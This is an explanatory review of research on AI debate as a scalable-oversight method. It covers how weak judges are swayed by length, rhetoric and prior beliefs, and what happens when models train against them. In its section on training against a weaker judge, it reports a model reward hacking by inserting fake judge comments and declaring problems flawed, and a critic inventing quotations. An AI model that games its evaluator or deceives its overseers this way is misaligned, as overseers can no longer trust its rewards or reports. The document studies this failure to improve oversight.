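Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to get reliable verdicts from a judge that knows less than the models it judges. A typical debate runs like this:

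1. Two equally capable models, often copies of one model, each receive one of two opposing answers to defend.
2. Each writes an opening argument.
3. Over further rounds, each reads what the other has written and attacks it.
4. The judge, who is a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer.
5. If the debate is part of training, the debater that the judge picked gets the reward.

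The case for debate is that a false answer must contain an error somewhere, and the opponent has an incentive to find it. A judge who couldn't have solved the problem may still be able to check the one step in dispute. An opponent of the solution that multiplied 40 by 5 and got 205 would only have to point at the multiplication. Irving and his co-authors therefore expected lying convincingly to be harder than refuting a lie. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) add in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that models' skill at refuting has to keep pace with their skill at arguing.

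The reward goes to whichever debater convinces the judge. A judge who can't follow the disputed step may favor the side that sounds more fluent or certain. A dishonest debater may also build an argument so tangled that its opponent can't isolate the mistake in terms the judge understands.

How well honesty pays depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge picks the right answer with probability a, a debater wins with probability a when it defends the truth and 1 − a when it defends a falsehood. The advantage of defending the truth is therefore:

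a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

With a judge who is right 58% of the time, that is 16 percentage points. At 50% accuracy it is zero, and below 50% the training would reward lying.

### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on 400 reading-comprehension questions. Only the debaters had the story. The stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this kind of experiment. Debaters could quote from the text, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after reading debates, compared with 48% without help. Human judges chose it 88% of the time after reading debates, compared with 60% without help.

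With a verified quotation, the judge can be sure that the story contains those words, but not that they are true. If a character gives an alibi that turns out ten pages later to be a lie, a debater could still quote the alibi accurately, and the judge would learn the truth only if the opponent quoted the later passage.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues alone for an answer that is right half the time, so no opponent can supply passages the model leaves out. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a review of this research, describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

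Debate may have succeeded in these experiments partly by giving the judge evidence rather than by exposing bad reasoning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weak models as judges. When the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

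Khan and colleagues' AI judge preferred longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones. It was also overconfident, whereas the human judges were underconfident.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, tasks where the judge sees everything. One model proposed a solution and defended it, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares this with consultancy, where the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The measure is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

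| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The critic helped in the three pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In those pairings the judge also tested the critic's objection, for instance by working through the input that supposedly broke the program. In the other two, the judge mostly summarised the critic's objection and checked the solution far less often than without a critic. Five pairings are too few to rule out that more capable models simply do better at all of this. The first gain in the table also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler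 prompt.

Where debate worked, it mainly reduced how often the judge approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful error in training because it rewards bad reasoning. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

Very weak judges may be more accurate when two models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% with the weakest judge but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. The comparison used only one pair of models.

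### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of debate for human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side. Judges answered before and after reading the debate. The AI judges discussed below had no special instructions about what to believe.

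| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2 and Gemma showed statistically significant changes. Gemma answered most questions correctly before reading the debates but did no better than chance afterward. The larger models had little room to improve, because the facts were probably in their training data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the case that matters most for oversight, where the judge doesn't already have the answer.

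The result for people is less solid than it looks. Their accuracy started almost nine points below 50%, so it would have risen by that much if the debate had left everyone guessing. The percentages imply about 92 participants and a margin of error of ten points, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Another group of about 127 people, who read a debate before discussing it together, reached 63%, which is clearly better than guessing. With a single consultant, accuracy slipped from 51% to 49%.

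Carro and colleagues also gave some AI judges a true or false general belief about the topic and had them deliberate in panels of seven. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

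People respond to rhetoric in debates too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side to be wordier, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit first impressions. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

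That figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The wordier versions also added a supporting reason, so they changed more than the wording. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself.

### Confident wrong answers

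A single adviser can mislead an AI judge more than a debate can. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B judge claims about Covid and the climate. Both models became more accurate when a single consultant argued for the right answer and much less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Debate gave steadier results, although GPT-4o's accuracy depended partly on whether the correct side spoke first.

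Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested debates without rebuttals. One model explained a true answer neutrally, another defended a false one forcefully and emotionally, and a third chose between them. For example, when the question was whether sharks can get cancer, the second model claimed that their unique immune system makes it impossible. The study tested five small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and each played all three roles in its own debates. Every model chose the false answer in some debates, often with high confidence.

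Agarwal and Khanna weight each mistake by the judge's confidence:

weighted error = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

Most of the judges did best on this measure when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. But the measure doesn't show how often forceful writing led a judge to choose the false answer, because the false answer was always the forceful one. A judge that believed the myth about sharks would have chosen the false answer even if both answers had been neutral. To separate the effect of style from that of mistaken belief, the test would also need a forceful true answer and a neutral false one.

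### Prior belief against good argument

An AI judge's prior beliefs can affect its ratings more than the quality of the argument does. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 27,756 arguments on subjective, harmful and misinformed claims and had 15 models rate their persuasiveness from 1 to 7. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Neither statement offers any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1.

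Differences of this kind averaged up to 3.4 points, depending on the model, topic and prompt. Zahraei and colleagues also found that one-sentence assertions that matched a model's training outscored well-made arguments for the other side, even when they prompted the model to judge only the rhetoric. None of their four prompts removed the bias on harmful or misinformed claims. When models gave high scores to assertions without evidence, their written reasons usually included a statement that the evidence was missing.

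A model's belief can change its score for a statement whether or not the belief is accurate, which weakens the defence that true statements are more persuasive than false ones. The team invented a man called Soriel Anvik, so there were no facts about him to know, and trained a model on documents praising him. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. The average shifts were much smaller, mostly between 1 and 2 points.

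These tests complicate the claim that AI evaluators reward eloquence. The evaluators chose a plain sentence over a well-made argument because they already believed the sentence. This is useful protection against persuasive falsehoods when the belief is right, but the models weren't checking the facts. When a document supported a claim the model had learned to reject, Gemma 2 9B kept its belief in 90% of misinformation cases and OLMo 3 7B in 19%. The evaluators in Shah and colleagues' test made the opposite mistake and trusted a faulty record, perhaps because they had no strong beliefs about internet standards.

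The same bias appeared when models judged debates. Two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, and on harmful claims Gemma scored the true side 2.2 points higher, GPT-4o-mini 2.1 and OLMo 0.4. A judge with this bias rewards honesty on questions it can already answer. On a question that a stronger model can answer better than the judge, a debater defending a correct but surprising answer would have to overcome the judge's bias as well as the opponent.

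*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but an AI judge rated their arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported when they argued against their beliefs. The questions were subjective, so this can't show which side was right, but it suggests that better-made arguments aren't necessarily more persuasive.

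### Training against a weaker judge

All these experiments test a judge on arguments from models that have never trained against it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a model trains on the judge's verdicts. The Google DeepMind team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on contest mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The team used an answer key, which played no part in this training, to measure how often the solutions were right.

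The solutions improved at first, but then accuracy fell while the rewards kept rising. The model had learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

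Kenton and colleagues track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong answers that it rejects, then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

These invented figures for 100 answers, 70 of them right, show why a rising reward can be a bad sign:

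| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Late in training | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

A developer without the answer key would see only the reward column.

The team then added a critic, played by the same model, whose reward was the share of votes the solver lost. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when rewards came from the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak, so a developer wouldn't have to guess when to stop training.

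This worked only because the team limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will normally end up exploiting the judge unless something restrains them. They also discuss another team's training runs, in which solutions improved but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

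The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did because it received no reward for agreeing. When the team weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply partly offset the damage.

In a separate test, the team rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, and the critic improved slowly. The same model had learned to recognise wrong answers reasonably well, so the difficulty was getting a weak or stubborn judge to accept the truth. Having the judge compare two solutions, as many résumé experiments do, didn't solve the problem either, because the model learned to exploit those comparisons even faster.

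### From selecting applicants to overseeing models

A judge that accepts a critic's invented quotation makes the same mistake as an evaluator that accepts an applicant's false claim to have spent a summer in a laboratory. Elasky and colleagues' weaker judges also deferred to critics and stopped checking solutions once a critic had commented, much as evaluators stopped comparing documents once they had an official-looking record.

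The size of a wording effect in a selection experiment doesn't carry over to training. Hwang and colleagues found that telling a grader it had approved similar solutions before raised its scores for wrong mathematics by about 3%, which would matter only to applicants near a cutoff. Kenton and colleagues' model found a similar trick without anyone suggesting it and came to use it almost every time. A selection experiment measures the effect of one particular rewrite, while training searches for the rewrite with the largest effect. If a trick works for one answer in 1,000, it would help about one person in a fellowship round of 1,200. A training run that included it in a million answers would reward it about 1,000 times, and each reward would make it more common.

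Self-preference should matter less in a debate between two copies of one model, because neither side has the more familiar style. It could still inflate rewards when a judge grades a model from its own family. The findings about hardship and famous universities concern applicants' backgrounds, so they have no obvious counterpart when a judge evaluates a proof.

Stronger judges help in both settings. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of a very small model's verdicts but only 12% to 15% of those from stronger models, and meaningless padding influenced the stronger models much less. An organisation selecting people can buy a better evaluator, but an AI developer whose newest model is its best does not have that option.

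A panel of AI judges adds little if they all make the same mistakes. Errors in repeated judgements from one of the stronger models correlated at about 0.7. A panel of n judges whose errors correlate at ρ is worth roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so at a correlation of 0.7, seven judges are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent.

The best results for debate come from mathematics and code, where an answer key can show whether the judge was right. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones without an answer key, and most grant proposals have none. A funder considering an AI critic could first test it on old proposals with planted flaws. The critic would need to find flaws that the evaluator misses, and the evaluator would need to check each complaint against the proposal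 before lowering the score.
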